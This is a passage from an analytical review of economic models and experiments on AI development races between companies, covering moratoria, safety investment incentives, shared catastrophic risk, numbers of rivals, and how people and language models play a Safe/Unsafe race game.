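| 88% | 0 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 3.9 | 17.8 |

A frontrunner that will probably win without racing gains little by taking a 15 per cent risk of disaster. The laggard will probably lose unless it races, so it will hold back only if it fears disaster much more.

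Suppose both states have a ratio of 2 and a government or an ally can help one of them get ahead. When the states are equally capable, both can pause if each trusts the other to do so, and there is then no risk. If one has a 73 per cent chance of winning, the laggard races whatever the frontrunner does, the frontrunner races in response, and the chance of disaster is 15 per cent. If the frontrunner's chance of winning is 88 per cent, it pauses even though the laggard races, and the chance of disaster falls to 6 per cent. It falls to 3 per cent when the frontrunner's chance of winning is 95 per cent.

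A moderate lead is therefore the worst case in this example, much as a modest subsidy can be worse than none in Jensen and colleagues' model. Helping one side works only if it leaves the other with almost no chance of winning, and even then it works less well than a mutual pause between equals.

Sharing the prize has no such middle range. When the winner's advantage drops from 1 to 0.7 for equal states, the value of C at which a mutual pause can hold falls from 1.6 to 0.8, and the value at which a state would pause while its rival raced falls from 8.9 to 5.9. When the states are unequal, the laggard's threshold is the one that prevents a mutual pause, so an offer to share the benefits would help most if the frontrunner made it to the laggard.

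Roussel and colleagues accept that the scope for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they believe governments are coming to see AI as more dangerous, which would bring a moratorium closer. Their evidence is mainly from 2023 and 2024: open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the international summit at Bletchley Park, and the creation of government AI safety institutes. It shows that governments took the risk seriously enough to study it, but not that any government considers losing control of AI several times as bad as winning is good. A stable pause would require that in most of the cases above.

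### Would customers pay for safety?

All these models treat safety as a burden that gives a developer no advantage over its rivals. One objection is that customers don't want dangerous products. If they pay more for safe ones, a careful developer could earn more than a careless one, and the conflict between safety and winning would weaken or disappear.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one company provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers reputational damage or pays the fine. Agencies will therefore pay more for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even if it isn't liable for accidents itself.

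The businesses can also do their own safety training. Each trains until the cost of additional data equals the saving from fewer accidents. If the cost of accidents is inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, making accidents four times as costly doubles the amount of data each business chooses. Competition leads the businesses to invest more in safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others.

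However, the provider may invest too little in safety. Its safety work benefits every business that uses the model, but it has to bargain with each one separately and gets only part of the gain. The businesses would be better off if they jointly paid for more safety, but they can't do so when each bargains separately. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards can correct this, though very strict ones could make the provider leave the market.

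This supports the objection for everyday failures such as toxic language and bad advice, where the buyer is harmed by an accident and there are enough accidents to learn from. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who aren't party to the sale, so a company that buys a slightly riskier model saves money while adding almost nothing to its own expected loss. Customers would also have no chance to switch developers afterwards.

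The model also assumes that no business can use AI to drive its competitors out of the market. Its main version has only one provider, so there is no race to build the best AI system. Tsoy sketches an extension with several providers, in which competition lowers fees but leaves investment in safety unchanged. Even there, a provider gains no lasting lead by being first. Customers' willingness to pay for safety can therefore make today's products more reliable without giving developers much reason to slow down in a race for a much larger prize.

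## How do more rivals and a shared danger change the division?

Most of the races discussed so far had only two developers. Adding more changes how each one divides its resources, and the effect depends partly on whether newcomers bring their own resources or split what the industry already has.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms shift a fixed pool of resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in disaster. There is also a critical number of firms. Below it, the firms expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above it, they expect to lose and race anyway. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It makes a disastrous arrival less likely when the number of firms is below the critical one, and more likely when it is above. (Numbers had the opposite effect in the weakest-link model of Polborn (2025), where extra developers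 usually reduced recklessness.)

### Why race at a loss?

In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's three authors work, Dziuda explains why a firm would pursue something it expects will harm it. A catastrophe would hit the firm even if it stayed out of the market, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

An extension of the fixed-budget illustration, which again doesn't come from a published paper, shows how this can happen and why the effect of resources can reverse. As before, a developer that puts a share a of its resources into speed has a safe AI with probability 1 − a if it wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. There are now n developers, and for each of them a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a disaster −1. The new ingredient is time. A developer's rate of success is proportional to its spending on speed, and everyone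 discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. Developer i's expected payoff is

[a_i · (1 − 2a_i) − Σ_{j≠i} a_j²] / (ρ + Σ_j a_j)

The numerator adds up each developer's rate of success times what that success is worth to developer i, which is 1 − 2a_i for its own and −a_j for a rival's. The term ρ is the discount rate divided by the yearly rate at which a developer would succeed if it put everything into speed, so more resources mean a lower ρ. When all the developers choose the same share, none can gain by changing it if

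ρ + (n − 1 − 4ρ) · a = (3n − 1) · a²

In the table, a developer with modest resources would need 20 years on average to succeed alone at full speed (ρ = 1). With ten times the resources, it would need two.

| Developers | Chance of disaster, modest resources | Chance of disaster, ten times the resources | Each one's average payoff when somebody succeeds, modest resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% | 0.14 |
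| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 6 | 27% | 29% | −0.15 |

The critical number here is three. With six developers and modest resources, each expects a discounted payoff of −0.09 from the race. All six would be better off if AGI never arrived, but a developer that withdrew alone would expect −0.16, because it would still face the danger with no chance of the prize.

Impatience explains why the effect of resources reverses. With two developers, each expects to gain when AGI arrives, so each wants it soon and would have a reason to hurry even without a rival. More resources shorten the wait, which weakens this reason, and each puts a larger share into safety. With six developers, each expects to lose when AGI arrives, so each has a reason to delay it, because a later loss counts for less. When everyone has more resources, any one developer can delay AGI by only a little, so this reason for restraint weakens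 and each puts a smaller share into safety.

The same equation shows what happens when developers split a fixed pool. Suppose the whole pool would let a single developer succeed in two years at full speed. A single owner puts 14 per cent of it into speed, two owners put in 22 per cent, three 25 per cent and six 28 per cent. In this illustration, these shares are also the chances of disaster.

The effects are small and their sizes come from the illustration, but the change of direction matters for policy. Restricting computing power could make a crowded race safer but a race between two leaders more dangerous. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and speed. The summary also describes a safety-first government project as a possible improvement. Such a project would add a competitor,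 so it would help only if its caution outweighed the effect of the extra rivalry.

### A loss that cancels out

Dziuda's explanation relies on a disaster hitting everyone, whoever causes it. David Tan takes this reasoning further in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two rivals can each deploy AGI now or let the other do it. Deployment costs I, the AI is safe with probability q, and a safe AI is worth V to whoever deployed it. If the loser gets nothing, the two payoffs are

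deploying first: q · V − (1 − q) · D − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − q) · D

Both lines include the expected loss from disaster, (1 − q) · D, so subtracting the second from the first removes it. A developer therefore prefers to deploy whenever q · V is greater than I, however large D is.

In the earlier example, deployment cost 1, the AI was 80 per cent likely to be safe and a disaster cost each side 10. Suppose the technology is worth 2. Deploying first gives −1.4 and letting the rival go first gives −2, so each side would rather deploy, although both would get zero if neither did. Both are willing to deploy from 1.25, but neither expects to break even until the technology is worth 3.75. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. If a disaster costs 100 instead of 10, the upper end of the range rises to 26.25 and the lower end stays at 1.25. (The paper's formula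 for the width of the region subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion is right.)

Tan names the assumption of equal losses as a limitation. The cancellation doesn't depend on that assumption, because each developer compares two of its own payoffs. A developer that would lose 1,000 in a disaster and one that would lose 1 are both willing to deploy at 1.25. The loss-to-stake ratio determined how developers divided a fixed budget, but it doesn't affect this decision.

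The argument also depends on the assumption that if one side waits, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous AI. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, a developer would compare the payoff from deploying with zero, and a larger D would discourage it from deploying. Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive. Tan's result differs for the same reason from a 2025 RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the loss from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two players in that model choose before the race begins, while Tan's are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate.

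The cancellation also fails if the two AIs aren't equally dangerous. Suppose a developer believes its own AI is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. With D = 10, deploying first removes ten percentage points of risk, which is worth 1 and covers the whole cost of deployment. The developer would then deploy even if the technology were worth almost nothing to it. Tan calls this extra incentive, which grows with fear of disaster, the saviour premium. If the developer instead believes its own AI is ten points less likely to be safe than its rival's, the threshold rises to 2.86.

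Tan concludes that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would do little to slow the race, since it would mainly raise estimates of D. This seems too strong. Developers could also learn from an accident that their own systems are less safe than they thought, which lowers q. A developer can also wait when its rival isn't ready to deploy, as Tan accepts when reliable monitoring confirms this. The argument is therefore most convincing for the last weeks of a close race and much weaker for the years before.

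A penalty that falls only on whoever deploys doesn't cancel out. In the example, a liability of 20, twice each side's loss from a disaster, would raise the threshold from 1.25 to 6.25, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two rivals together. Tan wants developers to set the money aside before deployment, since nobody could collect it after an existential catastrophe. Tan admits that no company could deposit twice the cost of a global disaster. A full liability could therefore work only for accidents that society survives.

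### When a shared loss does restrain developers

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about shared danger. In its model, two firms can change their speed of development at any time, and each sees what the other does. Safety improves at a steady pace that neither firm controls. Whenever the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety, a disaster could strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

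The loss is as widely shared as in Tan's model, but the firm in front can limit the danger by pausing. The danger stops growing, then shrinks as safety catches up. If a firm lets its rival get ahead, the rival can also choose to pause, and has a reason to because it has its own future profits to protect. A firm can therefore benefit from pausing alone, which is impossible when its rival is certain to go ahead.

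If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, it is no longer an equilibrium for them to race in every situation, but it is an equilibrium for them to keep pace with safety when they are level with each other. In between, both strategies are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose each firm's profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both develop at full speed, and safety advances at half that speed. Keeping pace with safety then earns each firm more than racing if racing carries a constant risk of at least 10 per cent a year. If the risk is lower, even two firms that could sign a binding agreement would race, because they count only their own profits and not the harm to everyone else.

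A larger shared loss restrains a developer only if holding back makes the loss less likely. Holding back can do so during years of research, but it may not when the developer is making a final decision about whether to deploy before an equally dangerous rival.

### Three reasons to hurry

Gan's model includes both a shared danger and a contest, so it allows a comparison of how much each contributes to speed. It covers a takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that puts more computing power into capability research arrives earlier, and the chance of winning a commercial prize depends on arrival dates through the logit form:

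p_i = exp(−κT_i) / Σ_j exp(−κT_j)

T_i is developer i's arrival date in months, and κ measures how much a head start helps. In Gan's base case κ is 0.075, so arriving a year earlier multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who arrive at the same time wins 55 per cent of the time.

Each developer also keeps some value, B, whether or not it wins the prize, Π. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys all of this for everyone. Developer i maximises

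(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for time) × (B + Π · p_i)

Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also means spending longer at each level. In Gan's base case the first effect is stronger, so slower development is safer.

Suppose three level developers compete for a prize worth three times B. If one of them waits a month, discounting reduces its expected payoff by 0.25 per cent. Waiting also lowers its chance of the prize by about 1.7 percentage points, which reduces its expected payoff by another 2.5 per cent. The developer therefore needs a gain of 2.75 per cent to make up for the delay.

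The benefit of delay is a lower hazard, which is the running rate of catastrophe added up over the takeoff. If one developer delays, the hazard falls by a third as much as it would if all three did. The developer doesn't count the benefit to the other two. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if a joint delay would cut the hazard by three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent. A rule that slows everyone equally leaves the odds of winning unchanged, so a cut of 0.25 per cent is enough to justify another month.

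Gan calls these minimum cuts hurdles and divides the racing developer's 8.3 per cent into three parts: 0.25 for discounting, 0.5 for the hazard to others that it doesn't count, and 7.5 for the contest. The developer's hurdle is 33 times that of the common rule, which explains the large difference in outcomes:

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
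|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, with no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Research can continue on a 0.06 per cent share of computing power because Gan assumes that installed computing power keeps doubling every six months. After 69 months it has grown nearly 2,900-fold, and 0.06 per cent of it is more than the developer had in total at the start. Companies that had almost stopped improving their models might not keep buying chips at that rate. A less extreme rule, which limits the delay in arrival to a year, allows 7.7 per cent for research and leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

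### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

Removing the contest from Gan's race lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, out of the 69 that a common rule achieves. That suggests the contest is responsible for 91 per cent of the difference. A different order of removal gives a different answer, as the four combinations show:

| | With the contest | Without the contest |
|---|---|---|
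| Each developer counts only its own loss | 75% | 12% |
| Each developer counts everyone's loss from its own research | 33% | 6% |

If developers first count everyone's loss, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 per cent. Removing the contest after that lowers it by only another 27 points, or 39 per cent of the total fall. The two causes multiply each other because a developer that counts a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including better odds of the prize. Gan reports the average of the two orders, 65 per cent, but that average doesn't mean either cause is separately responsible for that amount.

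The contest's share is also large partly because of how Gan set up the calculation. The 18-month takeoff and 75 per cent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into research. Discounting and the uncounted hazard alone can't explain research on that scale, so Gan chooses a value of κ large enough for the contest to make up the rest. The figures describe a scenario, as Gan says, and aren't estimates of the danger from any real company.

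When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 per cent and recalculates everything, the contest explains 69 per cent of the difference if removed first and 20 per cent if removed second. The average is 44 per cent, so the uncounted hazard becomes the larger cause. Below a full-speed risk of about 12 per cent, no value of κ fits, because developers would put more than half their computing power into research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 per cent, but these estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the model's figure.

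The direction of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages. With a 36-month takeoff, a common rule still cuts research to almost nothing and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4 per cent.

Both causes would disappear if every developer published all its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would advance every system equally. A developer would then bear the full hazard of its research relative to the time it gained. In Gan's model, such developers slow to the same pace as under a common rule. But any delay in publishing, or any research kept private, brings back a head start. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

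### More developers in Gan's race

In Gan's model, each added developer brings its own computing power. Two developers each put 11 per cent of theirs into capability research and face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. With three, the figures are 50 and 75 per cent. With four, capability research reaches its ceiling of 95 per cent, because 5 per cent always goes to safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 per cent. Capability research rises because each developer has more rivals to take the prize from and counts a smaller share of the total loss.

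These figures assume that the total hazard at a given research share stays the same however many developers there are. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, the contest gives each one the strongest reason to hurry when there are three developers, and less reason when there are more. The total danger still rises with each added developer up to five, the largest number Gan calculates for this case.

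Gan, like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, finds that more rivals make a race more dangerous, even though newcomers split a fixed pool in one model and enlarge the pool in the other. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both models assume that firms are alike. A newcomer's attitude to risk could matter more than its entry into the race.

### If Gan's developers had unequal stakes

All of Gan's developers are identical. In the terms used earlier, the prize Π is a developer's stake and the value it keeps anyway, B, is its disaster loss, so each has a loss-to-stake ratio d of 1/3. If the ratios differ, Gan's payoff formula gives developer i a hurdle of

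3 · [r + κ · p_i · (1 − p_i)/(p_i + d_i)]

where r is the monthly discount rate. When all three are level, a developer with d = 1/3 requires the familiar 8.3 per cent. A cautious one with d = 1 requires 4.5 per cent, and a bold one with d = 1/9 requires 12 per cent.

The next table gives approximate equilibria calculated from Gan's formulas and published results. The first developer's ratio varies, while the other two stay at 1/3.

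| First developer's ratio, d | Its research share | Research share of each of the others | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 42% | 64% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 1/9 | 95% | 49% | 77% |

One cautious developer lowers the danger by about 11 percentage points, while one bold developer raises it by about two. The bold developer soon reaches the limit on research, and almost doubling its research share brings its arrival forward by little more than three months. The cautious developer falls far behind, with a 12 per cent chance of winning the prize, and its rivals slow down slightly in response.

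In Gan's model each developer adds its own hazard to the total, so caution by one of them always removes some danger. Under weakest-link risk, by contrast, the cautious developer would match the boldest and make no difference. Gan's three equal developers also start close to the most dangerous pace the model allows. In a slower, safer race, one bold newcomer could do much more harm.

### When one developer holds back

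A developer with an ordinary tolerance for risk might still slow down in the hope that others would follow. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

In the two-developer race with a fixed budget, such a commitment can benefit the developer that makes it. If both developers have a ratio of 1, each puts 20 per cent of its budget into speed, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, and each expects a payoff of 0.20. Suppose the first developer commits to putting only 10 per cent into speed. The second then does best by cutting its own share to 15 per cent. The chance of disaster falls to 13 per cent, and the first developer's expected payoff rises to 0.22, even though it now wins only 39 per cent of the time.

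The second developer's payoff rises to 0.38, so each would rather the other made the commitment. The first would also be tempted to break its commitment, because once the second had slowed to 15 per cent, the first's best choice would be 18 per cent. A promise that it could quietly withdraw would therefore achieve little.

Gan's three developers respond less helpfully. As one falls back, each of the others has a better chance of the prize. While that chance is below a half, a head start now improves it by more, which is a reason to speed up. Each also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. For a small change from a common pace, Gan shows that the second reason is stronger only if

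Π/B > N · (N − 2)

where N is the number of developers. For three developers, this is the threshold of three given earlier. With two, the rival always eases off, and with five the prize must be more than 15 times what each keeps anyway. Below the threshold, a developer that wanted to slow its rivals would do better to commit itself to going slightly faster, which is the opposite of what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hope for.

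Gan's base case lies exactly on the boundary for three developers, so a slight slowdown gets no response. Larger ones get a partial response:

| One developer's research share | Each rival's reply | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three adopted that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

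One developer's restraint achieves 27 to 30 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. This is less than a proportional share, even though the rivals ease off. In the two-developer illustration, one side's commitment achieves about two-thirds of the effect of a joint one.

In Gan's base case, the developer that nearly stops also makes itself worse off. The payoff formula gives each developer an expected payoff of 0.48 in the race, in units of B. If one of them cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its payoff drops to 0.38, while each of its rivals gets 1.01. If all three cut their research to that level, each gets 1.59. A developer could therefore sincerely want a binding limit on everyone and refuse to adopt it alone. In the UChicago Harris summary, Bueno de Mesquita similarly says that companies calling for regulation need not be acting out of public spirit,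 because common constraints ease the pressure on all of them. The limit does have to cover speed, and because the White House accord does not, Gan expects it not to slow the race.

In both models, developers cannot respond to their rivals' choices over time. Gan's developers each choose a single research share for the whole takeoff, and Fudenberg and Koh describe the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as one in which firms decide once and for all. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, a firm can pause, see whether its rival also stops, and start again if the rival doesn't. The firm risks only the ground it loses in the meantime, so pausing requires less trust in the rival. It loses more ground the longer the rival's progress stays hidden.

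## Do people in experiments race as the models predict?

One developer's restraint slows the others only if they respond to it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to each other in a simple online race played for money. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each player represented a company and competed against one other player.

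In every round, the two players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in the round itself, whatever the rival did:

| Player's choice | Earnings if the rival chooses Safe | Earnings if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and in a tie each player got 50.

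Winners and players who tied, but not losers, then faced a possible setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

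### The evolutionary model behind the game

The game is a version of an evolutionary model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In evolutionary models, players tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something at random, rather than working out their best choice. The models show which strategies become common in the population.

In the model of Han and colleagues, a safe developer moves at speed 1 and an unsafe one at a higher speed, s. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability p_r. Suppose the final prize is worth far more than anything developers earn along the way. Two unsafe developers then share the prize s times as soon as two safe ones would, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − p_r. Counting gains per unit of time, developers do better if all are safe when (1 − p_r) · s is less than 1, or

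p_r > 1 − 1/s

Safe behaviour spreads only at a higher level of risk. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, a safe developer wins half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, so it wins three times as much on average, and s times as fast. Safe developers therefore do better only if 3s · (1 − p_r) is less than 1, or

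p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

At s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, developers would all gain from being safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over. Han and colleagues recommend regulation in this range and warn that regulation below it would hold back useful innovation. That warning is based only on what developers gain and lose. If the prize is a long way off, developers may instead be more cautious than is good for them.

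Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found much less unsafe behaviour when a few developers had many more rivals than the rest. However, the developers in their model all compete for the same prize and differ in how many rivals they have.

### How far people were from the prediction

Races in the experiment were expected to last nine rounds on average. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 units each at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. But always choosing Safe isn't part of an equilibrium at any of these levels, because a rival who chooses Unsafe once can win by half a step at little risk.

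Fernández Domingos and Han worked out the equilibria for four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and copying the rival's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. At 10 and 60 per cent risk, both players choose Unsafe in every round. At 90 per cent, both start with Safe and copy each other, so neither ever chooses Unsafe. A player who follows this strategy against a rival who always chooses Unsafe stays half a step behind and loses the race, but avoids the risk and expects 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 units, compared with 7 from choosing Unsafe throughout.

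People should therefore have chosen Unsafe nearly always at the 10 and 60 per cent levels and almost never at the 90 per cent level. They chose it 64.0 per cent of the time at the 10 per cent level, 55.8 per cent at 60 and 56.4 per cent at 90. Fernández Domingos and Han can bring their evolutionary model close to these rates only by assuming that people have a weak tendency to copy successful players and often choose at random.

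The researchers had planned to compare 60 with 90 per cent, and found no difference. They added the 10 per cent group later. Its higher rate is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for players' backgrounds and paired players' influence on each other. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour in the race.

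### Does falling behind make people reckless?

The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than being behind did. If a player has an even chance of choosing Unsafe after a round in which both chose Safe, the estimated chance would be about 65 per cent had the rival chosen Unsafe instead. It would be about 57 per cent if both had chosen Safe but the player were one step behind. A player falls a full step behind after two rounds of choosing Safe while the rival chooses Unsafe.

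The paper's title overstates the evidence on falling behind. The effect of position appears clearly only after both players have chosen Safe. After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing. In the type of analysis they had planned, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the effects of position and of the rival's last move both fall just short of statistical significance.

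The results also don't establish that position matters more than risk. By the same estimates, raising the maximum risk from 10 to 90 per cent would lower a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 45 per cent. That effect is nearly as large as the effect of being a step behind, and just as uncertain. The evidence is stronger that people responded much less to risk than the theory predicts.

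The rules also give players who are behind a reason to choose Unsafe. Losers face no setback, and Unsafe earns 1.4 units more in every round, so a player who expects to lose should choose it every time, even without any fear of falling behind. A player who is ahead has more to lose. When the maximum chance of a setback is 90 per cent, one more Unsafe choice in nine rounds adds ten percentage points to that chance. In a real AI race, a disaster could hurt the loser too.

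Being behind is also different from having a lower stake. All the players competed for the same 100 units, so the experiment can't show how someone who cares less about winning would behave. A winner who had a setback ended up worse off than a loser only because they also lost their earnings from the rounds, usually between 9 and 18 units. That gives a loss-to-stake ratio of 0.1 to 0.2, so everyone in the experiment was in the position of a very bold developer. A setback harmed nobody else, so players never had to decide whether to protect others from a shared disaster.

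Still, the tendency to respond to Unsafe with Unsafe fits the fixed-budget models better than the standard contest model, in which a developer that is behind reduces its effort.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, came closest to people, who chose it 56 per cent of the time. Three of Google's Gemini models chose it 73 to 83 per cent of the time.

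The next table compares five of the models with people and with the evolutionary model in its main setting, at each maximum risk.

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
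| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 came closer to the theory at the two extremes. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

People varied far more than any one language model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of all the races into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players. Claude Opus 5 followed only two, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, while the gap between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano would do. A language model is therefore not necessarily a good stand-in for people just because its average is close to theirs.

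A model's instructions could easily affect its choices more than the game did. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very averse to them, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 51 to 98 percentage points. The label "Unsafe" may also affect the models' choices, since developers train them to avoid harm.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time.

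Pham and colleagues report results from the two OpenAI models for races with more than two players. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players.

These figures don't isolate the effect of extra rivals, because the earnings also change. When everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 1 unit a round with two players but loses 0.2 with five. In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33 per cent) than when it was leading (20 per cent). When the prompt included a risk-seeking executive, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50 per cent) than when leading (63 per cent). Pham and colleagues point out that a player who often chooses Unsafe will usually be in the lead as a result. This makes it hard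 to tell how being ahead or behind affects players' choices, including people's.

### Unequal players in laboratory contests

Economists have tested the Tullock contest itself for much longer, and they usually find that people spend more than the equilibrium predicts. March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, had 192 students in Munich buy lottery tickets for a prize of 200 points (€2) and later for one of 1,000 points (€10). In some sessions, every point bought one ticket. In others, one player in each pair got two tickets per point, which made that player twice as able. In equilibrium, each player spends a quarter of the prize when the two are equally able and two-ninths when one is twice as able. The table shows average spending after players gained some experience.

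| Player | Prize of 200: predicted | Prize of 200: actual | Prize of 1,000: predicted | Prize of 1,000: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 | 60 | 250 | 260 |
| Stronger | 44 | 59 | 222 | 259 |
| Weaker | 44 | 54 | 222 | 191 |

Equal players overspent by about 10 points at both prizes. The formula would predict this if the satisfaction of winning was worth about 41 points to players, whatever the prize. That adds a fifth to a prize of €2 but only 4 per cent to one of €10, so overspending in the laboratory is weak evidence about companies competing for billions.

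Stronger players spent about as much as evenly matched players did, although in theory they should spend less against a weaker rival. Only the weaker players clearly cut back. March and Sahm suggest that favourites come to feel they deserve to win and would be more disappointed to lose. If so, an advantage in ability raises a player's stake, so ability and stakes are not independent.

*Inequality and Competitive Effort* (Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2021) compared unequal resources, unequal abilities and unequal possible outcomes. Unequal outcomes are the most like unequal stakes. Total effort was highest when abilities were unequal, because the disadvantaged players competed very aggressively. In an earlier version of the paper (Fallucchi and Ramalingam, 2018), players with an advantage in ability mostly made sure they had a high chance of winning, while players with other advantages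 adjusted to what their opponents did.

This seems to contradict the finding that weaker players in Munich were discouraged. But in another experiment by Fallucchi and colleagues, disadvantaged players swung between giving up and matching their opponents. The weaker players in Munich also varied widely when the prize was 1,000 points, averaging 191 with a standard deviation of 209. Whether weaker players look aggressive or discouraged on average may depend on how many of them give up.

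*An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests* (Fonseca, 2007) also found heavy overspending, but inequality reduced total effort, as theory predicts. According to March and Sahm, both unequal players spent less than equal players did, although the prize was only 20 pence.

### When the prize is worth more to one player

These differences in ability test the contest model only indirectly, because both players still value the prize equally. Fonseca reports that in the experiments in Davis and Reilly's *Do Too Many Cooks Always Spoil the Stew* (1998), a player who valued the prize more reduced overspending.

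In *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista varied the value of the prize directly. One player spent first, and the other saw the amount before responding. This order of play changes the usual prediction that both players spend the same fraction of their stakes. Let V1 and V2 be the first and second players' stakes. If V2 is at most half of V1, the first player should spend V2, which leaves the second no reason to compete. Otherwise the first should spend V1²/(4 · V2).

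In the experiment, first players followed a much simpler rule, spending about half of their own stake on average. The table applies this rule to the stakes used earlier.

| First player's stake | Second player's stake | First player's predicted spending | Half of its stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 25 | 100 | 1.6 | 12.5 |

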